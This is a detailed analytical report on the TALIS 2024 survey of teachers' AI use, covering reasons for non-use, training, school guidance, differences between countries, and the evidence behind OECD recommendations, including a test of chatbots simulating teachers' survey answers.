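Teachers could not add to the OECD's list either. If the OECD had asked them to name their main worry in their own words, some might have said cheating, and others something not on the list.

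## Why other teachers did not use AI, and what training has to do with it

On average across OECD systems, three in four of the teachers who had not used AI said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with it, and about half opposed its use in teaching. About 38% of all teachers had received some training in AI in the year before the survey. Teachers with training were more likely to use AI, but the survey can't show that the training was the reason.

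### The reasons non-users gave

Non-users answered yes or no to each of five possible reasons for not using AI. The last column of the table is approximate because it multiplies each share by 64%, the average share of teachers who had not used AI.

**Reasons for not using AI, lower secondary teachers, OECD average, TALIS 2024 (%)**

| Reason | Non-users | All teachers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
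| Lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with AI | 75 | 48 |
| Did not believe teachers should use AI in teaching | 48 | 31 |
| Felt overwhelmed by new technology | 33 | 21 |
| Lacked the infrastructure | 12 to 75 | 8 to 48 |
| School did not allow AI in teaching | 12 | 8 |

The range for infrastructure is wide because neither the TALIS report's account of AI nor Education International's article gives a figure for it. Education International describes lack of skills as the most common reason and school bans as the least common, so infrastructure must fall between them.

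Teachers can use AI even if their school is poorly equipped, because a phone is enough to plan a lesson with a chatbot. Mpho, who teaches in a semi-rural part of South Africa, told the OECD that a lack of modern technology puts her students at a disadvantage. Yet AI use among South African teachers was above the OECD average.

The 48% of all teachers in the first row is a minimum for those who lacked AI skills, because the OECD did not ask AI users about their skills. Some of those users had probably tried a chatbot once and given up. The 48% of non-users who opposed AI in teaching is a separate figure that matches by coincidence.

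Many of these teachers were comfortable with other technology. On average, 75% of all teachers said they could identify suitable digital resources for their subject. If 48% of all teachers did not use AI and felt they lacked the skills to teach with it, then at least 23% (75 + 48 − 100) felt able to choose digital resources but not to teach with AI.

Fewer than 20% of non-users felt overwhelmed in Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Italy, Morocco, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, while more than 50% did in Croatia, the Flemish Community of Belgium, Japan and Serbia. Despite their low shares, Italy, Morocco and Türkiye were below the OECD average for AI use.

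These national figures are shares of the teachers who had not used AI, and the size of that group varies widely between countries. About a quarter of teachers in the United Arab Emirates had not used AI, so non-users who felt overwhelmed made up less than 5% of all teachers there. They made up more than 40% of all teachers in Japan, where more than 80% had not used AI.

The OECD's list left out some plausible reasons, such as lack of time and privacy worries, which teachers could report only as "other". Michigan Virtual's *AI in Education* (2026), an American report, includes both among its barriers, along with insufficient training and unclear policies.

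### How many teachers work under a ban

Among teachers who do not use AI, 12% say their school does not allow it in teaching. The TALIS report gives this as "one in ten teachers", and the Outlook repeats the figure. That wording suggests a share of all teachers, but the questionnaire put the item only to non-users. Education International confirms that the 12% is a share of non-users.

Non-users who reported a ban were about 8% of all teachers. The share of teachers whose school bans AI may be higher, because AI users had no chance to report a ban, and some may have planned lessons with a chatbot at home despite one. The share would be 8% if no user worked under a ban, and 12% if bans were as common among users as among non-users. "One in ten teachers" may therefore be about right for all teachers, although the OECD did not measure it.

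School bans on AI explain little of the non-use. If every school had lifted its ban and all the non-users who reported one had started using AI, average use would have risen only from 36% to about 44%. The real increase would probably have been smaller, since many of these teachers may also have lacked the skills to use AI or opposed its use in teaching.

### Lack of skill and objection

Education International notes that "only 48%" of non-users opposed AI in teaching, and takes this to suggest that many want to use it but don't know how. The published figures can't confirm this, because teachers could report both that they opposed AI and that they didn't know how to use it. At least 23% of non-users reported both (75 + 48 − 100), and as many as 48% may have.

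Between 27% and 52% of non-users, or roughly 17% to 33% of all teachers, therefore lacked the skills to use AI but had no objection to it. Training could most easily turn these teachers into users, but some of them may not want to use AI. A physical education teacher, for example, might have nothing against chatbots but see no need for one.

Some non-users said both that they lacked the skills to teach with AI and that they objected to its use in teaching, and it is unclear which came first. A teacher who thinks AI has no place in a classroom has little reason to learn about it, and may lack the skills for that reason. Another may object mainly because they have never seen anyone use AI well. Training would probably do little for the first teacher but might change the second one's mind. The data can't show how many teachers of each kind there were.

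### Who had training in AI

The share of teachers whose professional learning had included AI ranged from almost 76% in Singapore to 9% in France, according to Education International. It was above 60% in Kazakhstan, Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but only 16% in the French Community of Belgium. The OECD asked this question only of teachers who had done some kind of training, but about 96% had, so counting all teachers would hardly change the average of 38%.

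For comparison, 74% of teachers had training in subject knowledge and 67% in teaching with digital tools. The OECD says it "may be surprising" that so many teachers had already trained in AI, and sees this as a sign that training can adapt quickly.

That seems right, but the 38% shows only that the topic came up. TALIS did not measure how long training lasted, so a short webinar counts the same as a long course. Professional learning also includes activities that teachers start on their own, so the figure does not measure what governments or schools provided.

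Even after this expansion, more teachers reported a high need for training in AI (29%) than in any other area. The share was higher among experienced teachers (30%) than among those with up to five years' experience (24%). It was above 50% in Costa Rica, Morocco and Shanghai, and below 20% in six systems, including Estonia, Italy and Slovenia.

About 48% of all teachers did not use AI and lacked the skills to teach with it. At least 19% of all teachers lacked these skills but did not report a high need to learn them. Some may have reported a moderate need, and others may not have wanted to use AI.

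Almost 20% of teachers reported a high need for training in AI but had received none. The share was just over half in Morocco and about a third in Chile, Costa Rica and Türkiye. The OECD suggests that this could reflect barriers to training or courses that do not match teachers' needs. Time is the most common barrier to training in general, reported by 63% of teachers, 25 percentage points more than in 2018.

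Training does not seem to have met much of the need, though. If "almost 20%" means 19%, a high need was nearly as common among teachers with AI training (10 out of 38, or 26%) as among those without it (19 out of 62, or 31%).

This small average difference combines opposite patterns in different education systems. In about half of systems, teachers with AI training were less likely to report a high need for training, which the OECD takes as a sign that the training worked. In eight systems, they were more likely to report a high need. The OECD suggests that the training there may have been poor, or may have made teachers more aware of what they did not know. Another explanation is that teachers who feel they need training are more likely to sign up for it, which would make even good training look ineffective.

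### Whether training leads to use

Education International reports a "strong relationship" between training in AI and using it, but does not say how large it is. It concludes that education systems are guiding teachers' use of AI and that teachers are not using it independently.

This is doubtful for at least some countries. In France, 14% of teachers had used AI and 9% had been trained in it. Even if every trained teacher also used AI, more than a third of the teachers who used it had no AI training that year.

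American teachers show the same pattern. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey, 85% used AI but fewer than half had received any AI training or information from their school, according to Government Technology. At least 35% of the teachers, or about four in ten users, must therefore have used AI without any training or information from their school.

The link between training and AI use could arise in several ways. Training may give teachers the skills and confidence to start using AI, or teachers who already use it may choose courses about it. A government or school may also promote both at once, for example by adding AI features to teachers' software and then running courses on them. The TALIS data can't show whether training or use came first, because the questions about each covered the same 12 months.

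Comparing teachers at different school levels within a country partly tests whether national policy explains the link between AI training and AI use, since national policy is the same for all of them. In Australia, primary teachers were 30 percentage points less likely than lower secondary teachers to have trained in AI, and 19 points less likely to have used it. In Slovenia, upper secondary teachers were more likely than lower secondary teachers to have trained in AI and to have used it. Training and use therefore go together within some countries as well as between them, although a national campaign aimed at teachers of older students could produce the same pattern.

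A better test would use the TALIS data to check whether teachers with AI training used AI more than colleagues without it in the same school. This would remove most of the influence of school leaders and equipment, but it would not distinguish teachers who started using AI because of a course from those who took the course because they were already interested.

Teachers' readiness to use AI may also depend on whether they think it is useful, as well as on their skill. In the Estonian survey, belief in AI's practical benefits was among the strongest predictors of use. Teachers may have formed that belief by using AI. But if the belief came first, a course that explains only how to write a prompt will not persuade teachers who doubt that the result is worth having.

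Low use does not always mean a large unmet demand for training. In TALIS, teachers in Estonia used AI slightly less than the OECD average, but fewer than 20% reported a high need for training in it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a national programme called AI Leap has since given 3,000 teachers and 20,000 students access to AI learning applications in a pilot for the 2025–26 school year. If use rises among these teachers, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is due to any training and how much to having the tools.

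American trends don't settle the question either. The share of school districts that trained teachers in AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 48% in 2024, according to RAND figures reported by the education news site K-12 Dive. Teachers' use roughly doubled around the same time, but the tools also improved and became better known. Districts planned more training for autumn 2025, but the share of teachers using AI stayed near 60%. If they provided it, the extra training brought in few new users, though it may have helped existing users do more.

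Researchers could answer the question by offering training to a random half of schools and then comparing teachers' use of AI. No published trial appears to have done this by late 2026. The two English trials mainly measured planning time. The planned trial of guidance on Microsoft's Copilot should provide better evidence, because only one group will get the guidance.

The quality of training probably matters as much as the amount. In a 2025 American survey, only 15% of teachers said their school or district provided adequate training in AI, and 13% were very confident about using it to support students' learning, according to Project Tomorrow's *Students Have Outpaced Adults in AI Adoption* (2026).

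### Where the "6%" figure for clear rules comes from

TALIS asked non-users about bans, but not whether their school's rules were clear. Most of the recent evidence on clarity is American, and the most striking figure, from the yearly AI Index by Stanford University's HAI institute, is that only 6% of teachers find their school's AI policy clear. The Index gives two versions of this figure, and *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026), a news article on The Next Web, gives a third.

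| Where the 6% appears | What it describes |
|---|---|
| AI Index, chapter highlights | Teachers who say their schools' AI policies are clear |
| AI Index, main text | Schools with clear, comprehensive policies, according to teachers |
| Constantin | Teachers who call the policy clear, among those whose school has one |

The base of the 6% figure makes a big difference because, according to the Index, only about half of American middle and high schools have an AI policy. If 6% of all teachers have a clear policy, that is about 12% of those whose school has one. If Constantin's reading is right and the 6% counts only teachers whose school has a policy, then only about 3% of all teachers have a clear one.

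Stanford HAI credits the 6% figure only to "a teacher survey". The same page links to research by several organisations, including RAND, Project Tomorrow and the College Board, which runs university entrance tests. The College Board's brief is a possible source because it has a section on high school AI policies, but the Index does not connect it to the figure. Without the original question, it is not safe to quote the figure as a share of any particular group.

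Other surveys have also found that rules are unclear, but with less extreme results. Educators for Excellence (2025), an American teachers' organisation, found that just under a quarter of teachers called their school's AI policy very clear. *Schools' AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students* (Langreo, 2025) reports that 60% of 990 educators disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them. The word "comprehensive" may explain much of the gap between these results and the 6%, since a school can have a clear rule about cheating and none about marking or student data.

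### What guidance teachers had in 2026

Gallup's 2026 survey is a better guide, because its method and sample are known. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports that Gallup surveyed 2,069 American public school teachers in February and March. Only 18% had formal guidance, such as a written policy, on using AI for any of ten work tasks. Another 48% had only informal guidance, such as conversations or shared habits, and 34% had none.

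*Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) correctly reports the same result as 82% of teachers having no formal guidance, though more than half of those teachers had some informal guidance.

The 18% happens to match the share of principals in RAND's 2023–24 survey who reported any school or district guidance on AI. By 2026, however, 66% of teachers had guidance of some kind, although principals and teachers may judge this differently.

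Guidance was especially rare for the more sensitive tasks. 58% of teachers had no guidance on marking and feedback, and 69% had none on one-to-one teaching. Of the teachers who had guidance on marking, 10% said that it discouraged AI, which is about 4% of all teachers. If American teachers resemble teachers elsewhere in this, explicit discouragement can't be the main reason why so few of them mark with AI.

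Guidance on preparing lessons and materials was more positive, and most teachers who received it said it encouraged them to use AI. Formal guidance was more encouraging than informal guidance. For making student materials, 69% of teachers with formal guidance said it encouraged AI use, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. A written policy may therefore be a sign that a school wants to encourage AI use rather than restrict it.

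Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that teachers at schools with an AI policy were more likely to have used AI. As with training, it is unclear which leads to which. Clear rules may reassure hesitant teachers, but a school may also write a policy because its teachers already use AI. Schools with policies are also more often in wealthier and more urban communities, according to Stanford HAI, and their teachers may have had more training. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts trained teachers in AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones.

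If about 60% of American teachers use AI and only 18% have formal guidance, at least 42% use AI without formal guidance, which is most of those who use it. International schools may be in a similar position. Tes' *International schools are adopting AI at pace* (2026) reported in December that many use tools such as Google's Gemini, but few routinely assess the risks.

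## Why use differs so much between countries

About 75% of lower secondary teachers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had used AI in the year before TALIS 2024, compared with 14% in France. Differences in training and in the general popularity of chatbots match this pattern better than differences in equipment, teachers' age or administrative work, but every explanation has clear exceptions. Teachers' opinions of AI also vary widely between countries, though some of that variation may come from differences in how people answer surveys.

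### From 14% to 75%

Yanatma collected most of the European figures below for the broadcaster Euronews in *How are teachers in Europe using AI in the classroom*. The last column comes from a chart in the Outlook that ranks countries by the share of internet users who used ChatGPT.

**Lower secondary teachers who had used AI in the previous 12 months, TALIS 2024**

| Education system | Used AI (% of all teachers) | ChatGPT use in the population, against the OECD average |
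|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 75 | Above |
| United Arab Emirates | About 75 | Not in the chart |
| New Zealand* | 69 | Above |
| Australia | About 66 | Above |
| Chile | 55 | Below |
| Romania | 46 | Below |
| Norway* | 40 | Above |
| Flemish Community of Belgium | 40 | Above (all Belgium) |
| *OECD average* | *36* | |
| Finland | 27 | Below |
| Türkiye | 24 | Below |
| French Community of Belgium | 23 | Above (all Belgium) |
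| Japan | Under 20 | Below |
| France | 14 | Below |

The gap of 61 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error, but the exact ranking of countries is less certain. School News ranks New Zealand third in the world, although fewer than a third of the sampled teachers there answered the survey. Norway's figure also needs the asterisk for non-response bias, but Yanatma's article omits it.

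Differences between countries can also be larger than differences between school levels. Shields reports in *Global survey shows high use of AI by Australian teachers* that Australian teachers are more likely to use AI than teachers elsewhere. About 47% of Australia's primary teachers used it, a much lower share than among its lower secondary teachers but still above the OECD average for lower secondary.

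The gap between countries is wider for particular tasks. According to the OECD's country note on France, 50% of French teachers who used AI had generated lesson plans or activities with it, which is about 7% of all French teachers. In Chile, about 37% of all teachers had done so.

Geography explains little of the difference between countries. Yanatma finds that use tends to be lower in Western Europe than in Eastern Europe and the Western Balkans, but neighbouring countries in the east differ greatly. Use was 46% in Romania and 22% in Bulgaria, 46% in Czechia and 29% in Slovakia, and 52% in Albania and 28% in Montenegro. Yanatma also gives the European Union total as 32%, which confirms that Education International's 41% did not come from that total.

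### What governments had done by 2024

The case for public policy as an explanation is strongest in Singapore. Its government launched a national AI strategy in 2019, and the education ministry has since added AI features to the national learning platform. According to the OECD, the platform can recommend what students should study next, comment on their short answers and help teachers analyse students' writing. The OECD doesn't say when each feature was added, so some may have come after the survey, which the ministry says ran from April to August 2024.

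The ministry credits its platforms and training for teachers' quick adoption of technology. It has an obvious interest in crediting its own work, but about three-quarters of its teachers had trained in AI, twice the OECD average.

France had done much less by the time of the survey. Yanatma points out that its nationwide AI training for public schools began only in 2025. Fewer than one in ten teachers had received any AI training in the year before the survey. The 14% figure therefore dates from before France's main training effort and can't be used to judge whether that effort worked.

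In France, 24% of teachers reported a high need for AI training, compared with an OECD average of 29%. A shortage of courses may therefore be only part of the reason for low use there.

Teachers' use of AI in Estonia was slightly below the OECD average, and it reached that level before the national programme, AI Leap, started in the 2025–26 school year. In the Estonian teacher survey that the Outlook cites, confidence, access to tools and support from the school were among the strongest predictors of use, and schools can provide some of these without a national programme.

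Ruochen Li, a senior project manager at the OECD, told Yanatma that countries offering more AI training have higher use. A spokesperson for UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, pointed to national strategies in some countries and stricter rules based on students' age in others. Age rules seem a weak explanation for the TALIS figures, because teachers mostly used AI to prepare lessons, and rules based on students' age don't prevent that.

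New Zealand is the clearest exception to the policy explanation. School News reports that it lagged behind other countries in developing a national AI strategy, yet 69% of its teachers had used AI. Non-response probably can't explain this away. Only 31.5% of the sampled teachers took part, so for the true figure to equal the OECD average, the share of users among the others, $x$, would have to satisfy:

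$$0.315 \times 69 + 0.685 \times x = 36$$

This gives $x \approx 21$, so teachers who did not answer would have to use AI at less than a third of the rate of those who did. The two groups likely differ somewhat, but such a large difference is unlikely.

### Equipment, age and administrative work

In France, 50% of teachers who had not used AI said their school lacked the infrastructure for it, compared with an OECD average of 37%. Non-users who said this make up about 43% of all teachers in France and 24% on average across the OECD.

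A rough test is to set these teachers aside and see whether the gap between France and the average shrinks. In France, that leaves the 14% who used AI and another 43% who had not used it but did not report an infrastructure problem. The OECD averages are 36% and about 40%. The share of AI users among the remaining teachers is then:

$$\text{France: } \frac{14}{14+43} \approx 25\% \qquad\qquad \text{OECD: } \frac{36}{36+40} \approx 47\%$$

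The gap is still about 22 points. The test is imperfect because the OECD did not ask AI users about infrastructure, but it suggests that better equipment alone would not have brought France up to the average.

Differences in online teaching also match differences in AI use, but only in some countries. In Singapore, where AI use was high, 81% of teachers worked in schools that had taught at least one lesson online or in hybrid form in the previous month, compared with 16% on average and 8% in France, where AI use was low. But the share was also at least 40% in Japan, where fewer than 20% of teachers had used AI, and in Estonia, where AI use was below average.

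Age is the weakest explanation. Teachers in Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are among the youngest in the survey, averaging 38 and about 39, yet only 24% had used AI in Türkiye, compared with about 75% in the Emirates. French teachers average 45, the same as the OECD as a whole, so age does not explain why their use differs from the OECD average. Chile, where teachers average 41, fits the idea that younger teachers use AI more, but Japan does not, because at least a fifth of its teachers are under 30.

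Younger teachers within a country may still be more inclined to use AI. The OECD found that teachers under 30 were generally more likely than those over 50 to use digital tools for all the tasks it listed. In the Estonian survey, however, older teachers were slightly more likely to use AI, after accounting for factors such as readiness. Either way, teachers' ages don't differ enough between countries to explain much of the difference in AI use. If teachers under 30 were 30 percentage points more likely than everyone else to use AI, a country where they made up 25% of teachers would have a rate only 6 points higher than one where they made up 5%.

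Administrative work explains at most part of the variation in AI use between countries. Teachers with less paperwork have less reason to use AI for it, which may help explain why use is lower in France than in Singapore. Full-time teachers in France spend 1.5 hours a week on administration, half the OECD average, while those in Singapore spend four. But Japanese teachers spend almost five hours on it and rarely used AI.

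Preparation time is a more relevant measure, since teachers who used AI mostly used it to learn about topics and plan lessons. French teachers spend 7.2 hours a week preparing lessons, close to the average of 7.4. By this measure, they had about as much to gain from AI as teachers elsewhere, but they were much less likely to have used it.

### Chatbots, language and attitudes to technology

Teachers may bring to work the tools they and their friends already use. The chart in the Outlook, which the OECD took from the World Bank paper by Liu, Huang and Wang, allows a rough test of this. Singapore ranks first. Australia, New Zealand and Norway are also well above the OECD average, while France, Italy, Türkiye and Japan are below it.

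The rank correlation is about 0.6 for 16 countries whose place in both rankings is clear, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. This is fairly strong, but it is probably inflated because most of the European countries among the 16 come from the top and bottom of the TALIS results.

Chile and Romania account for about half of the mismatch between the two rankings. Both rank below France for ChatGPT use in the population, but their teachers were at least three times as likely as French teachers to have used AI. South Africa is near the bottom of the chart, but the share of its teachers who had used AI was above the OECD average. In countries like these, teachers may differ more from the general population, or they may have used other tools, since the chart covers only ChatGPT. The chart also includes data from both 2024 and 2025, so it does not exactly match the survey.

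Language may also explain some of the difference. Use was above the OECD average in all seven TALIS systems where English is an official or main language: Singapore, New Zealand*, Australia, the United States, Alberta*, South Africa and Malta. Chatbots were trained mostly on English text, so they may have been more useful to these teachers in 2024, and advice on using them was easier to find in English. But use was also high in Chile and Albania, where English is not an official or main language.

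Belgium is a useful comparison because its two main school systems are in the same country but teach in different languages. In the Flemish Community, 40% of teachers used AI, close to the share in the Netherlands*, which was between the OECD average and 40%. In the French Community, 23% did, which was closer to the share in France. Chatbots could already write good French in 2024, so the quality of their French is unlikely to explain the gap. Policy is a more likely explanation, since each Community runs its own schools. French-speaking teachers on both sides of the border may also have followed the same public debate about AI, but this is a guess.

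Li also mentioned social attitudes to technology in schools, and the TALIS data partly support this explanation. In Austria, Finland, France, Sweden and the French Community of Belgium, fewer than half of teachers agreed that digital tools improve academic performance, and fewer than 40% in each had used AI. In Albania, more than 95% agreed and 52% had used AI.

Whether teachers expect a benefit seems to matter more to how many use AI than whether they worry about technology. In Italy and Türkiye, far fewer teachers than in Australia thought that digital tools can distract students, but only about a quarter of all teachers there had used AI, compared with about two-thirds in Australia.

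### Three patterns of opinion

Tao and colleagues calculated benefit and risk scores for all 55 systems from 278,383 teachers' answers, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A teacher who gave 3, 3, 2 and 4 to four benefits and did not know about the fifth would score 3. A system's score is the weighted mean of its teachers' scores.

These scores can rank countries differently from the OECD's percentages. A country where every teacher agrees with a statement has a score of 3 and a percentage of 100. A country where half the teachers strongly agree and half disagree also has a score of 3, but its percentage is 50.

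Tao and colleagues found that differences between countries were large compared with those among teachers in the same country. They describe three patterns:

| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| High benefits, low risks | Viet Nam, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan |
| Fairly high benefits, high risks | Australia, United States, New Zealand*, Alberta* |
| Lower benefits, high risks | France, Denmark, Finland, Sweden, Norway* |

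Use was above average in all four English-speaking systems, despite their teachers' concerns. Use was low in France and Finland, where concerns were also high but teachers saw fewer benefits. This again suggests that expected benefits matter more than perceived risks. Norway is an exception. Its use was slightly above average, although its figures are marked with the asterisk.

### Whether an "agree" means the same everywhere

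In some cultures, people are more inclined to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. If this adds the same amount, $a$, to every answer in a country, both scores rise, but the difference between the benefit score $b$ and the risk score $r$ stays the same:

$$(b + a) - (r + a) = b - r$$

A habit of agreeing with survey statements therefore can't explain why teachers in Viet Nam saw high benefits and low risks, or why French teachers saw the opposite. It could partly explain why both scores were high in English-speaking countries.

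A habit of giving favourable answers is harder to rule out, because it would raise the benefit score and lower the risk score. There are signs of it elsewhere in TALIS. According to the OECD, fewer than 5% of teachers in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Viet Nam reported a lot of stress at work, compared with 19% on average and more than 30% in Australia. French teachers were more negative than average on many topics. For example, 51% felt comfortable teaching social and emotional skills, compared with 86% on average, and 35% said their training had improved their teaching, compared with 55%.

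These answers may reflect real differences in working conditions and training. Teachers in the more positive countries did not always choose the answer that reflects well on them. For example, only around half of teachers in Azerbaijan and Viet Nam said that intelligence can be developed. France also had the smallest share of teachers who said they had used AI, and answers to that yes-or-no question depend less on how people use a scale. The contrast between France and Viet Nam is therefore probably real, but it may be smaller than the survey suggests.

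Translation is another problem. The English questionnaire includes the statement that AI "jeopardises" students' privacy, and a translator could easily choose a milder or stronger verb. The difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" may also vary between languages.

A score of 3 may not mean the same in Hanoi as in Paris, even though Tao and colleagues found that teachers' answers were consistent within each set of five statements. Their measure of consistency, Cronbach's alpha, was 0.90 for benefits and 0.85 for risks, out of a maximum of 1. But alpha would not change if every teacher in a country added half a point to every answer. One remedy is to have everyone also rate the same short fictional example, which shows how people in each country use the scale. The AI questions in TALIS didn't include one.

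### Asking AI models to answer as teachers

Some researchers use chatbots to simulate people's opinions, which would be a cheap way to fill gaps in a survey. Tao and colleagues tested this with eight model configurations, one with extended reasoning and one with little or none from each of four companies. They asked each to respond to the ten statements as a primary or secondary school teacher, first without naming a country and then as a teacher from each of the 55 places. They repeated every request ten times.

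When no country was named, all the models overstated the benefits teachers saw, with scores close to or above the highest national average. Most also overstated the risks, and GPT-5.2 scored them higher than teachers in any country did. The typical result combined very high scores for both benefits and risks, which no country's average did.

Naming the country helped little. The table shows the results when a country was named. The error is the average distance between a model's score for a country and the teachers' score, on a scale from 1 to 4. The correlation shows how well the model ranked the countries.

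| Model | Reasoning | Benefits: error | Benefits: correlation | Risks: error | Risks: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | High | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Low | 0.38 | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | High | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
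| Grok 4 Fast | High | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 Fast | None | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Most models gave every country nearly the same benefit score. Gemini, the exception, ranked countries by benefits much better than the others, but its scores were the furthest from the teachers' own. A model can have a small average error by giving every country a similar score near the middle, but such scores would be useless for comparing France with Viet Nam. More reasoning did not reliably improve the scores, and it made Gemini and Grok clearly worse on risks.

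Some of the errors may come from the design of the test. Teachers answered in their own languages, but the prompts were all in English, which Tao and colleagues say may have reduced the differences. The models had also learned from text written after the survey, so if teachers have become more positive about AI since 2024, some of the overstatement may reflect newer opinions. Stronger models released since the test might do better. But on these results, a chatbot's answer is a poor substitute for survey data on countries that did not take part in TALIS, such as Germany and the United Kingdom.

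## What the OECD concludes from the figures

The Outlook makes four main recommendations about teachers: train them to use AI, build educational AI tools with their help, give them clear guidance, and leave the final judgement on AI's output to them. TALIS best supports the recommendation on training, because many teachers felt they lacked the skills to use AI. The survey did not ask teachers which tools help students learn, so the case for educational tools depends on experiments. The advice on guidance and judgement depends mostly on expert opinion.

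### What each recommendation rests on

| Recommendation | TALIS | Experiments the OECD cites | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train teachers | Shows a demand for skills | None isolates the effect of training | Training should be continuous |
| Build educational tools with teachers | Nothing on tools | Several trials of tools, but none of co-design itself | Teachers should help design the tools |
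| Give clear guidance | Covers only school bans, and only for non-users | None | Most of the case |
| Keep human judgement over AI's output | Shows that most teachers expect errors | Mixed results | Most of the case |

Even for training, the survey supports only part of the OECD's argument. It shows that teachers want to learn about AI, but not that courses improve their teaching. The English planning trial doesn't show this either, because teachers received ChatGPT along with a guide to using it, so the guide's effect can't be separated from ChatGPT's.

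In his slides from May 2026, Vincent-Lancrin calls for ongoing teacher training instead of one-off courses. Of 29 education systems, he counts 15 with rules on digital skills in initial teacher training, but only three with such rules for serving teachers. Another 14 have guidelines for serving teachers but no rules.

The OECD is less specific about guidance. On its web page for the Outlook, it asks governments to set clear expectations on privacy, safety, bias testing, suitability for students' age and transparency. These are mainly requirements for developers, and a teacher could not tell from them whether to use a chatbot to draft comments on an essay.

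The OECD also advises that students first learn to work without generative AI, then with educational tools and only then with general-purpose ones. This fits teachers' concern that students may misrepresent work as their own, but TALIS did not test whether the order works. That advice rests on expert judgement, informed by experiments with students.

### The case for educational tools

Much of the OECD's argument is based on the trial in Turkish high schools. Both the ordinary chatbot and the tutoring chatbot raised students' scores during practice. But in the exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and students who had used the tutoring chatbot scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

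The 17% is a relative difference, not a gap in percentage points. If the students without AI had averaged 50 marks out of 100, for example, a score 17% lower would be 41.5.

In his editorial, Cormann gives the practice results for both versions and then writes that students did 17% worse once they lost access. He doesn't say this figure applies only to the ordinary chatbot, so a reader could easily conclude that the tutoring version also harmed learning.

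But students who used the tutoring version learned only about as much as those with just notes and a textbook, even though they gave more than twice as many correct answers during practice. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal would expect an effective learning tool to raise exam results, and they take the result as a hint that some tools described as educational may underperform. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against leaving students alone with an ordinary chatbot than it is for buying them an educational one.

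Better evidence for educational tools comes from a physics course at Harvard, where Kestin and colleagues compared lessons in class with an AI tutor that students used at home. Both followed the same teaching principles. Students learned more in less time with the tutor. The difference in learning was 0.63 standard deviations, which is large for education research. However, the trial lasted only two weeks, and Harvard undergraduates are probably better than most 13-year-olds at working alone.

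A trial in nine Nigerian secondary schools had a different result. De Simone and colleagues found a medium-sized gain in learning among students who worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, in an after-school programme where teachers showed them how to use it and gave them prompts. The comparison group had no access to Copilot, but the OECD does not mention whether those students also had extra lessons. If they didn't, the extra lessons could explain part of the gain.

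If the Nigerian result holds, a government might reasonably spend money on training teachers to use ordinary chatbots well. The OECD recommends both such training and the development of educational tools, but none of these trials compares the two.

### Tutor CoPilot

The strongest evidence that AI can improve teaching, as opposed to saving time, comes from a trial of Tutor CoPilot, a tool that researchers at Stanford University developed for human tutors. The trial involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from underserved groups in the United States. The tutors taught mathematics online by exchanging text messages with pupils.

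When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can open the tool and choose a way to respond, such as asking a guiding question. The tool then drafts a message that the tutor can edit before sending. The researchers built it on GPT-4, using observations of how expert teachers deal with mistakes. Dorottya Demszky, one of the researchers, told the OECD in an interview for the Outlook that the model performed significantly worse without this expert input. Her account gives some support for designing tools with teachers, though she helped develop this one.

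The share of pupils who passed the short test at the end of a lesson was 4 percentage points higher on average with the tool. Pupils of the weakest tutors gained most, but the Outlook is inconsistent about which tutors these were. Its overview gives a gain of 9 points for pupils of less experienced tutors and 7 for pupils of tutors with low quality ratings. A later chart gives the 9-point gain for pupils of low-rated tutors, whose pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. The chart is probably the better source because it includes the pass rates.

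In the trial, tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking or guided them with questions, which may explain why their pupils did better. Tutors without it more often gave away the answer or offered general encouragement.

It is unclear how well live suggestions would work in a classroom. A tutor typing to a pupil has time to read a suggestion, but a teacher in front of 25 students may not. Demszky said that the suggestions could distract teachers, and that her group was considering showing them only during pauses, such as when students work on problems. The results published in the Outlook also do not show whether tutors kept their better habits without the tool.

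### Replacement, complementarity and augmentation

In chapter 7 of the Outlook, Mutlu Cukurova of University College London describes three ways of dividing work between teachers and AI. A lesson on adding fractions shows how they differ.

In replacement, AI does the task with little or no teacher involvement. For example, a teacher asks a chatbot for a complete lesson plan and teaches it unchanged. This saves the most time, a benefit Cukurova doesn't dismiss because the world needs an estimated 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by 2030. But the teacher may not have thought about what their class will find difficult.

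In complementarity, the teacher and AI each do what they are better at. For example, AI finds from the last test that eight students added the denominators as well as the numerators, getting 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. The teacher decides to spend the lesson on this mistake, asks AI for exercises at two levels of difficulty and removes the unsuitable ones. The teacher stays in control, but according to the overview, this does not usually make teachers more skilled.

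Augmentation requires the teacher and AI to question each other's ideas. Suppose the teacher's draft begins with the rule for finding a common denominator. AI objects that students could copy the rule without seeing their mistake, and suggests first asking whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. The teacher agrees, because a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts here, but rejects AI's proposed group activity as too long. The final plan is better than either would have written alone, and the teacher has learned a way to expose the mistake and can use it without AI.

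Cukurova sets a demanding standard for augmentation. If $H$ is the teacher's performance alone, $A$ is AI's alone and $H[A]$ is their performance together, then:

$$H[A] > \max(H, A)$$

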